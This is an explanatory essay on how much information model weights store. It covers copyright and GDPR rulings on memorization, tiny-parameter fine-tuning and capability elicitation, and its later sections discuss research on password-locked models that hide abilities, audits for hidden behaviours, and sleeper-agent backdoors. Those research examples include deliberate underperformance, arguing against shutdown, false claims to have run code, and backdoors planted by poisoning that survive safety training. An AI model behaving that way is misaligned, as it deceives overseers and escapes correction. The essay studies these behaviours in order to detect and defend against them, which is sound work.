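If a model's weights contain a copy of a photograph or a song, anyone who downloads the model may be making another copy. According to Lemley and Cooper, more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending, but until November 2025 courts paid little attention to the legal status of the model itself. Most of the suits challenge the copying developers do to train a model, and a growing number concern its outputs.

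### Two gigabytes, for and against

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in California in 2023, a group of artists claimed that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of its training images. The defence argued that billions of images cannot fit in a file of about two gigabytes.

Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint in October 2023 but allowed the artists to amend it to explain what they meant by compressed copies. He also rejected their claim that the model was an infringing derivative work, a category that includes translations and film versions. Lemley and Cooper read such rulings as rejecting only the idea that a model is by definition a derivative work of everything in its training data.

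In their amended complaint, the artists used the two-gigabyte figure against Stability, quoting Emad Mostaque, the company's chief executive until 2024. He had said that Stability compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The artists also cited research in which people had extracted training images. In August 2024 Orrick let the main copyright claims go ahead. He did not consider it an obstacle at this stage that the works might exist in the model only as mathematical representations.

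Counting bits refutes Mostaque's statement if "recreate" means reproduce exactly. But the artists only needed their own works to be in the file, and the average number of bits per image does not rule that out. Orrick did not have to settle this, because on a motion to dismiss an American judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the defendant would then have broken the law. The file-size defence disputes the facts, so it could not end the case at that point, and Orrick's ruling does not show whether it would succeed at trial.

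Another Californian case, *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), went further in the developer's favour. Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the books used in training, but still held that the training was fair use, an exception in American law that permits some unlicensed copying. The plaintiffs had not alleged that any infringing text reached users. On that reasoning, Anthropic did not need to show that the books were too big to fit in its models.

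The US Copyright Office said in a May 2025 report that a model's weights may infringe copyright if the model has memorized a substantial amount of protected expression from the work in question. No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy, according to Lemley and Cooper.

### What Getty did not claim

The English judgment in the Getty case contains an explicit parameter-count argument, but the result did not depend on it. Getty had dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that Stability trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The remaining claim was about importing and distributing an "infringing copy". Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty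 argued that the weights met this definition because training had involved copying its pictures, but it expressly did not claim that the weights contained any of them.

The High Court of Justice accepted Professor Brox's calculation, which supports his statement that the weights cannot store *all* the training images. In their joint statement, the experts also addressed the images collectively, agreeing that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images". According to a technical primer that both sides accepted, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorize individual images, probably because of duplicates in the training data combined with images that have little in common with the rest.

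The judge, Joanna Smith, nevertheless found that the weights have "never contained or stored an infringing copy". The calculation does not establish that for any single picture, but no such proof was needed because Getty had conceded the point and nobody had produced a memorized Getty picture. At most, the calculation helped Smith describe what kind of thing the model is.

She decided the case by interpreting the statute, holding that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some time. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), the court had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second in which it held Sony's data. Smith also rejected Stability's argument that only physical objects can be infringing copies, so a file in the cloud can be one too. Both holdings would help a claimant who could prove that a model had memorized a particular picture. Such a claim could have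 large consequences, because Smith accepted that UK downloads of Stable Diffusion perhaps ran into the millions.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. In her decision, quoted by Tobitt (2025), she wrote that the point of law has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. The legal news site Mondaq reports that she refused Stability permission to appeal against her finding of trade mark infringement. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty still maintains that an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the work, so the appeal is unlikely to test what Stable Diffusion stores.

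### Nine songs in Munich

A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which represents composers, songwriters and publishers, had brought the case. OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific training data and only reflect what they have learned from the data as a whole. The court ruled that OpenAI infringed copyright both by memorizing the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in the chatbot's answers, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports. It largely granted GEMA's demands for an injunction, information and damages. According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), it dismissed only a further claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

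*Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, by Bird & Bird, the law firm that represented Stability in London, sets out the reasoning. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Very simple prompts, such as a question about the text of a named song, reproduced them. The texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, so the court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model, which is what EU law requires for a reproduction. OpenAI objected that GEMA had not identified specific data in the model corresponding to a lyric, but the court did not think this was necessary.

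The court's reasoning about information is sound, although it did not count bits. At one bit per character, a lyric of 1,500 characters takes 1,500 bits, and a song title supplies only a few dozen. Unless the chatbot looked the lyrics up online, nearly all the rest must have come from the weights. Nine such lyrics take 13,500 bits, which about 3,750 parameters could hold at 3.6 bits each, so OpenAI could not have won this case by pointing to the size of its models.

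*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, contrasts the two judgments and suggests that courts may be treating the technical form of the stored information as decisive. The difference in evidence explains the outcomes at least as well. GEMA showed that the model could produce nine works, while Getty did not claim that the weights contained any copy and relied instead on how Stability had made them. Smith's test also depends on whether the article contains a copy, and GEMA would not obviously have failed it.

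The German decision covers only those nine lyrics, as the European Audiovisual Observatory points out, and it is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### The European court's first case

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first such case, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher whose news articles Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly used. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

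The Hungarian court had asked, among other things, whether training a language model on news articles reproduces them. Advocate General Szpunar considers this question hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He discusses the trained model itself only when addressing this question, and warns that some of his views there are provisional. He believes that EU law generally permits training under its exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, according to a CJEU press release (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The Munich court had found this exception clearly inapplicable to the memorized lyrics. The two views are compatible if the exception covers the copies a developer makes for analysis but not a lasting copy in the finished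 model.

Szpunar advises the judges to focus on the chatbot's answers. Gemini retrieves news articles from the web while it prepares an answer, so the text need not be in the weights. In his view, whether an answer infringes the publisher's rights should depend on whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, and whether the answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the user no longer needs the original. Under this test, proving that the weights are too small to hold the articles would not help Google. Szpunar's advice does not bind the judges, who have not yet decided.

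### Can the information be there without being a copy?

Defenders of the developers can accept that a model has memorized a text and still deny that its weights are a copy. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the Munich judgment, argues that developers make ordinary copies when they collect their data and temporary ones during training, but that the finished model is a huge collection of numbers that nobody can open to read a song. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* likewise describes memorization as a probabilistic encoding that people cannot perceive, and examines whether it should count as reproduction.

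Being unreadable does not stop a model's weights from being a copy, since a compressed file is also unreadable without the right program and is still a copy. A better version of the defence is the proposal in the IPKat post that a copy exists only when someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. People normally decompress a compressed file to use it, but they don't normally spend hours searching for the one prompt that makes a language model produce a forgotten paragraph. This test would therefore protect a developer whose model yields a text only under attack. It would not have helped OpenAI much in Munich, because people normally use a chatbot by asking it plain questions. According to the post, the proposal does not entirely solve the problem of memorization.

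The blog TechnoLlama compares training to a person reading a copy of a text in one country and reciting it in another. The recital may be a reproduction, but it is a separate act from making the copy. The comparison helps explain why a developer might be liable for an output but not for the model. It does not fit cases where a company distributes the weights, because other people can then copy the model, which they can't do with a reader's memory.

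Cooper and Grimmelmann defend the opposite view in *The Files are in the Computer*. They define a piece of training data as memorized if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. They argue that a model that has memorized a work in this sense is a copy of it under copyright law. The memorization happens during training, and a user who later extracts the text only reveals it. A filter can stop the system from showing the text but does not remove it from the model.

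Lemley and Cooper think that courts applying current American law will most likely take a more practical approach and hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Cooper co-wrote both papers, and Lemley has represented the defendants in several of the American cases, including *Andersen* and *Bartz*.

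A parameter count does not settle whether Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel or *The Da Vinci Code*. The *Harry Potter* novel is an easy case under either approach, because the model reproduces almost all of it from a few opening words. *The Da Vinci Code* is harder, because the model has memorized most of the book, but even many attempts would extract only a small part of it. Courts that behave as Lemley and Cooper expect would probably find no copy. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, the answer depends on how much of the book someone can reconstruct by any method and whether that portion is substantial.

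### Personal data

Data protection law raises the same problem for much smaller pieces of data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to correct or delete the personal data it holds about them. If a model contains personal data, these rights may extend to it.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that language models hold no personal data. Its main argument concerned how models represent text rather than the models' size. It said that a model splits a name into tokens and learns mathematical relations between such fragments, none of which identifies a person. The authority knew that models sometimes output personal details from their training data but did not think this showed that they store personal data. It concluded that people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over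 the model itself.

The argument about fragments is weak. A computer stores even an ordinary letter about someone as a series of numbers, none of which identifies anyone on its own. The information about the person lies in the combination. If a model's weights make the right birth date highly probable after someone's name, they carry that information in the same way, regardless of how it is classified legally.

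In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected a general exemption for models. In Opinion 28/2024, it accepted that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and required a case-by-case assessment. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain them through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use. The French authority, CNIL, followed the same approach in its 2025 guidance and expects developers to examine whether their models resist attempts to extract personal data.

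The Board's test is about what people can get out of a model, and the Munich court approached the song lyrics the same way. Model size would be a particularly poor substitute for this test because personal data can take up so little space. A birth date takes about 16 bits and an arbitrary ten-digit telephone number takes 33, so at 2 bits per parameter, about 25 parameters could hold both. The birth dates and telephone numbers of a million people take about 49 million bits, or about 6 megabytes.

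## What does a very small update reveal about a model?

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a language model to 91% on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, by training only 13 parameters. At 2 bits each, 13 parameters hold 26 bits, which is less than a ten-digit telephone number takes. An update that small cannot contain everything a model needs to read a word problem and work out the answer, so most of it must already have been in the other parameters.

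A very small update lets us apply the parameter-count argument in reverse. If the finished model stores a target that takes K bits, and training added at most U bits, then the model already held at least K − U of those bits before training. The same subtraction showed that Llama 3.1 70B must have stored nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel.

For a skill, though, nobody knows K. The smallest trained network that adds ten-digit numbers has 62 parameters, so an update of that size might contain the whole skill of addition. It is easier to put an upper limit on U, because the changed parameters can hold only so many bits and training cannot add more information than its data and settings contain.

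### Abilities that tests miss

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but a model can fail such a test even though it has the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability itself. If the task is to translate single French words, a prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French dictionary. Testers can't try every prompt, so they can rarely show that a capability is absent. A capability is hidden from them if a working prompt exists but they don't know it.

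Few natural examples are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They trained a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, they locked a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters so that without the password it wrote code like Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion. They could then measure the model's real ability with the password and see how much of it a method recovered without the password.

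Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered most of the locked capability. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough, and 512 worked little better than 4. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Demonstrations from one easily recognizable group of problems also unlocked the other groups. Fine-tuning on one capability could also unlock others that the researchers had locked with different passwords. This last result is the best evidence that the abilities were already in the model, because a demonstration of one skill doesn't show how to perform another.

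Elicitation did not always work fully. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced answers that were better than Llama 7B's own but worse than those given with the password. On explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations left the model far short of its performance with the password. When nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognize good answers, reinforcement learning often still works. It has the model try many answers and makes the rewarded ones more probable. Roger and Greenblatt point out that this could fail if a model deliberately underperforms and never tries a good answer that training could reward.

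*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced another way of locking models and compared methods of unlocking them. Fine-tuning again worked best. Showing examples in the prompt worked reasonably well, but directly changing the model's internal activity did not.

A password-locked model is built to have a hidden ability. When fine-tuning succeeds on an ordinary model, it may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The same uncertainty arises when facts return after unlearning.

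### Thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and kept all of them frozen. The usual way to adapt a frozen model is LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Even the thinnest possible version has about 3 million parameters for a Llama model of similar size. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

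W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

1. U, Σ and V come from the frozen matrix itself. V contains the input patterns to which W responds most strongly, U contains the output patterns they produce, and Σ contains the strengths of the responses. TinyLoRA uses only the two strongest.
2. Each P is a 2 × 2 matrix of random numbers that stays fixed. It determines how the two patterns mix.
3. The numbers v₁ to vᵤ are the only ones that training adjusts, and many weight matrices share the same ones.

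When v is a single number, setting it to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and raising it shifts every entry of the matrix by v times a fixed amount. Training that one number can therefore change millions of weights at once, but only in a direction that the frozen weights and the random matrices have already set.

At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take 208 bits, or 26 bytes, so training could reach at most 2^208 different models. The random matrices carry no information about arithmetic. If each answer takes 10 bits, 208 bits can hold about 20 answers, so the update can't be a list of solutions to the test.

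The model was trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K's 7,500 practice problems. It went through the problems three times, writing four solutions to each problem every time, and got a reward for each solution with the right final answer. With 120 trained parameters instead of 13, it reached 95% accuracy.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The paper's main discussion gives a starting score of 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. But its table of results for a second experiment, which trained on harder problems, gives 88.2% for the same untrained model. That starting score comes from other researchers' measurements, and 76.0% is the score the table gives for a smaller Qwen model. The harder tests in the second experiment show a clearer improvement:

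| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from training all of the model's parameters. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so scores on it are imprecise.

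Tiny updates worked better on larger models. They also worked better on Qwen than on Llama, which needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, but reached 85% on GSM8K with 500.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, did much worse. It reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a written solution contains much besides the method, such as word choice and layout. Supervised training counts every token equally, so the model has to use capacity on these details too. A reward depends only on the final answer, so over many attempts, whatever helps earn rewards builds up and the rest cancels out.

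This explanation is a hypothesis, and training the model to imitate its own solutions might have given different results. In any case, 26 bytes were enough for 91% accuracy, but supervised training did not find a setting of those bytes that achieved it.

### One bit per answer

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman of that AI company, explains why reinforcement learning needs so little room. Suppose a model writes a solution of 1,000 tokens and a program marks it right or wrong. The kind of reinforcement learning common for language models, called policy gradient, then changes the parameters by the product of two things:

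- the direction that would make this solution more probable, which depends only on the model and on what it happened to write
- the advantage, a single number for how much better or worse than average the reward was

Only the advantage depends on the marking. The update therefore cannot contain more information about what earns a reward than the advantage does:

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(advantage),

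where G is the update, R is the rule that assigns rewards, and H is entropy. If a solution is simply right or wrong, the limit is one bit. A model that succeeds nine times in ten gets only about 0.47 bits per attempt, and a model that never succeeds gets none and learns nothing. A written solution of the same length supplies about 1,000 bits, at Thinking Machines' estimate of one bit per token.

In one of the article's experiments, a Llama model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At no more than one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, and even the smallest LoRA adapter, with 3 million parameters, did as well as training the whole model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits, about as much information as a dozen novels. In the GSM8K experiment, the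 model attempted 7,500 problems four times on each of three passes. The rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits, and the 13-parameter update could store only 208 bits.

Counting bits also helps explain the results with password-locked models. A demonstration of 300 tokens supplies about 300 bits, while the answer to a four-option question supplies at most 2 bits. One long demonstration may therefore contain as much information as a few hundred multiple-choice answers.

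Computation can produce a skill that takes very few bits to specify. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet someone who has just read them plays badly and gets better by practising, without being given any more rules. In the same way, rewards might specify a goal in a few bits, while millions of attempts work out how to reach it and write the method into the weights. It therefore doesn't follow that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviours the model already had, as some people conclude. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes their argument.

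However long training lasts, a 26-byte update can hold at most 208 bits of what the model learns. The size of the update is therefore better evidence that most of the ability came from the original weights than the number of rewards is. Thinking Machines also limit their claim to policy-gradient methods, since a method that trains a model to predict its surroundings could learn much more from each attempt.

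### Eliciting and teaching

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that could distinguish elicitation, which brings out an existing ability, from teaching a new one. Before the model trains on each example, they count how many bits it needs to encode the correct answer. They add these up and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new answers:

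EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the codelength of answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ are the parameters just before the model trains on that example, and n is the number of examples. L_test(θ*) is the average codelength of a new answer under the final parameters θ*. The result, excess description length, is the information from the training answers that helps the model answer new questions.

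Suppose a model can already perform eight operations on a pair of numbers, such as adding or multiplying them, but has no indication of which one the user wants. It is then trained on ten examples. If each operation gives a different result, the model assigns each result a probability of 1/8, so the first correct answer takes 3 bits to encode. That answer identifies the operation, so the other nine take no bits, and neither do answers to new examples. The excess description length is therefore 3 − 10 × 0 = 3 bits. Learning those 3 bits shortens every future answer by 3 bits, because the model could already perform the operation.

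Excess description length does not count memorization. If the answers are a thousand coin tosses, encoding them takes 1,000 bits, and the finished model still needs 1,000 bits to encode a thousand new tosses. The difference is zero, even if the model has memorized every toss. A low value therefore does not mean that an update stores little. The measure also counts only the answers, so it may leave out something the model learns from the questions.

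Donoway and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no answer can supply many bits about which rule applies. This is true when the answer is surprising. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then "yes" identifies the rule and supplies 10 bits, but it comes up only once in 1,024 times. On average, a yes-or-no answer can't supply more than one bit about the rule. The paper's claim that the mutual information can exceed the answer's entropy is wrong, so it doesn't remove the limit of one bit per reward.

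Teaching looks different when an ability has many independent parts. Take a task with 100 unrelated concepts, where an answer takes one extra bit until the model has seen an example of its concept. If examples come up at random, the expected excess description length after n of them is approximately

100 × [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)], with u = n/100.

After 10 examples, this is about 0.5 bits, or 0.05 per example. It is 53 bits after 179 examples (0.30 per example) and 96 bits after 500 (0.19 per example). The number of bits per example rises while the examples are still introducing new concepts, then falls as they repeat old ones. In the case with eight known methods, it falls from the start.

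Donoway and colleagues report the same contrast in experiments with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning. For elicitation, excess description length per token fell steadily as the training set grew, but for teaching it rose at first. When they shuffled the answers, this measure dropped to nearly zero. The strongest evidence comes from changing what a model knew beforehand. After they had taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a related task that had previously required teaching behaved like elicitation and took 10 to 100 times less information.

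*Bits That Count* uses the same measure and finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

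Given these results, a low excess description length is good evidence of elicitation in supervised training if performance improves a lot. The measure also depends on the training method, so comparisons have to use the same method. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, so we can't use it to determine what happened in the experiment with 13 parameters.

### Looking for hidden behaviours

Almost any large model can flatter a user or leave out a warning, so an auditor needs to know how readily it does so. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for such tendencies by making a behaviour harder to learn. They fine-tune the model on 200 to 450 examples of a suspected behaviour, typically for 100 steps, but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. Another language model then grades how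 strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. They divide this score by the score after training all the parameters to get the share of the behaviour that the limited training recovered. If the model had a hidden tendency, this share should be higher than in a control.

The first experiment used five versions of Qwen3-8B made to misbehave only when their instructions indicate that nobody reviews the answers. One version leaves out clear risks, and another argues against being shut down. Each has a control version that always behaves well. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters could distinguish the misbehaving versions from the controls for all five behaviours, while ten standard ways of provoking the behaviour, with 100 answers for each, could not.

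The other experiments used seven models from AuditBench (a collection of models with hidden behaviours) and two publicly available models with tendencies that other researchers had found.

| Model and behaviour | Control | Fraction that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Qwen3-8B | matching versions without the behaviour | 3–10% for most, 10–50% for leaving tasks unfinished |
| Seven AuditBench versions of Qwen3-14B | ordinary Qwen3-14B | most clearly 10–20% |
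| Gemma 3 27B, expressions of distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 15–25% |
| Gemma 3 27B, expressions of distress | the same model learning to answer in Greek or to mention birds constantly | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, false claims to have run code | the same model learning to lash out or to recommend hard drugs | 5–10% |

With 5% of the parameters, Qwen3.6-35B recovered 64% of the false claims about running code and none of either control behaviour. An earlier automated search had found prompts that triggered the false claims but none that triggered the control behaviours. The AuditBench result suggests that an auditor may not have to guess a hidden behaviour exactly, because the examples used there were only related to it. For a model trained to be sceptical of certain AI laws, for instance, the examples argued for deploying advanced AI quickly.

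The evidence here is the difference in how easily the models learned the behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the update being too small to store it. The AuditBench models used rank-16 LoRA adapters. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, such an adapter has about 48 million parameters, and a tenth of them can hold 77 million bits, far more than 200 examples contain. The controls could have stored the behaviour too, and they did learn it when more parameters were free to change.

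The method therefore depends on good controls. Safety training has probably taught Qwen not to recommend hard drugs, which could make that behaviour harder to learn than one the model merely lacks. Models from different companies may also respond differently to restricted training in general. The first experiment avoids both problems because each model differs from its control only in the hidden behaviour.

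Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there, and have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method requires examples of the suspected behaviour and does not reveal what triggers that behaviour. An auditor also has to try training several different fractions of the parameters, because the right fraction varies. Training too few parameters teaches the model nothing, and training all of them removes the difference.

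### Was the skill already there?

Qwen's scores on mathematics tests may partly reflect problems it has already seen. Morris and colleagues mention this as a possible reason Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Llama. Thinking Machines used Llama for their GSM8K experiments because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. If Qwen had memorized test problems, the 13 parameters might mainly have helped it recall their solutions. The frozen weights would still have contained the information, but as a set of answers rather than a skill. Testing on problems written after Qwen's training would distinguish recall from skill.

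Some Qwen models have improved on mathematics tests even when they were trained with random rewards, which had nothing to do with the answers. Such rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from habits that the model already had and that training happened to strengthen. This supports the view that the ability was already there, but it also means that a gain does not prove that the model learned from the rewards. Morris and colleagues do not report a run with random rewards, which would show how much of the gain depended on rewarding correct answers.

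A very small update may improve a model's answers by changing only its style, for example by making its solutions longer, if the knowledge was already stored. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) offer a similar explanation in *Tina* for their results with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with a LoRA adapter raised its score on AIME 2024 from 23% to 43%, or six more problems out of 30, at a cost of about $9. They believe that training quickly adapted the format of the model's reasoning and left its knowledge largely unchanged. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is established. If longer solutions account for the improvement, asking the original model to write them should produce much of the same gain.

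Researchers also add information when they choose which run to report. Picking the best of M runs adds at most log₂ M bits. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each update size and kept the best, which adds at most 2.8 bits to the 208. Choosing among a million settings would add only 20 bits, which is far too little to add a skill. But picking the best run can inflate a score, because the best of several noisy results is usually partly lucky. The same applies to *Tina*, whose 43% comes from the best saved version of the model.

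The hardest case for the inference is a small change that combines existing parts into something new. Imagine a network with two unconnected parts, one that translates French into English and another that answers questions in English. Training a single weight, a change of at most 16 bits, might connect them, and the model could then answer questions in French. The network already had all the vocabulary and facts, but it had never carried out the whole task, and perhaps no prompt could have made it do so. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, it did not possess the ability before the change, even though it already contained nearly all the information needed.

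A tiny update therefore shows that the change needed to give the old model the ability can be described briefly, but not that the ability already worked. This matters when people can reach the model only through prompts, since they cannot make the missing connection themselves. If anyone can download and fine-tune the weights, the missing connection offers little protection, because a 26-byte file is easy to share.

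## How much room does a sleeper behaviour need?

A sleeper behaviour can be little more than a new connection between abilities that a model already has. It needs a way to recognize the trigger and a switch to something else the model can do, such as answering in German or complying with a request it would normally refuse.

### What a trigger costs

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000^5, or about 3 × 10^23, such sequences, so naming one takes

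5 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 78 bits.

If the switch has to pick one of a million things the model can do, that takes another 20 bits, for a total of 98. Seven 16-bit parameters have room for all of them. At 2 bits per parameter, the usual figure for learned facts, storing them would take 49 parameters.

A trigger needs even less storage if the model already recognizes it. Choosing one year out of a century takes less than 7 bits. The behaviour needs more storage if it includes something new to the model. For example, a fixed output of 100 arbitrary tokens would take another 1,560 bits.

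These figures count the information that picks out one trigger and leave out the circuit that uses it. To react to five tokens in order, a network has to gather information from five positions, combine it and pass the result to later layers. If the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, a single neuron that reads them all and writes back to them all has 8,192 weights. A detector made of ten such neurons would involve about 82,000 parameters. That is about 0.001% of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the same weights could also serve other functions through superposition. If someone picks the trigger at random and the model reacts to that sequence alone, 78 bits is the minimum information the weights must hold, not an estimate of how many parameters the behaviour occupies.

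A less exact test needs fewer bits. Singling out a share q of all inputs takes −log₂ q bits, so a test that accepts one input in a thousand takes about 10. But *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out that finding a behaviour of probability p by random sampling may take on the order of 1/p samples. Each extra token in the trigger adds only 16 bits to what the model must store, but makes a blind search 50,000 times as long. At a million attempts per second, trying every five-token sequence would take about 10 billion years. A tester can shorten the search by trying likely triggers first, or by looking for the behaviour without its trigger, as Kane and colleagues do with limited-parameter fine-tuning.

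### Behaviours that researchers planted

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to be helpful during evaluation but harmful in a certain context. The trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the harmful behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more exactly, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

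*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) notes that the behaviour was more likely to survive in larger models. Storage is an unlikely explanation, since a year takes so few bits to store. Survival depends on whether later training changes the relevant weights, and training on prompts without the trigger may do little to change them.

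Unlike Hubinger and colleagues, Souly and colleagues planted a behaviour during pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of public text that outsiders can tamper with. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each combination three times and added some runs on more or less data, for a total of 72 models.

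At every model size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to attack.

Dividing capacity equally among the training tokens would still not have ruled out this result. At 3.6 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, each token gets 0.18 bits. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, so their share is about 76,000 bits, nearly a thousand times what a five-token trigger takes. At the token-to-parameter ratio of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on far more text for its size, their share would still be about 800 bits.

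In the experiment, the share for 100 documents was about 30,000 bits, which was also plenty of room for the behaviour, but the attack failed. The limiting factor seems to have been exposure. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on the poisoned text.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The model also did about as well on ordinary tests. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the output to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. They did not test whether behaviours planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training.

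The more recent *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted behaviours meant for AI agents. The attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off, but the study's budget didn't cover larger models. The planted output was always a fixed string, so the study doesn't show whether an attacker could plant a behaviour that adapts to its surroundings as durably. Such a behaviour might use more of what the model has already learned and need fewer stored bits, but it could be harder to teach.

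### A switch to broad misbehaviour

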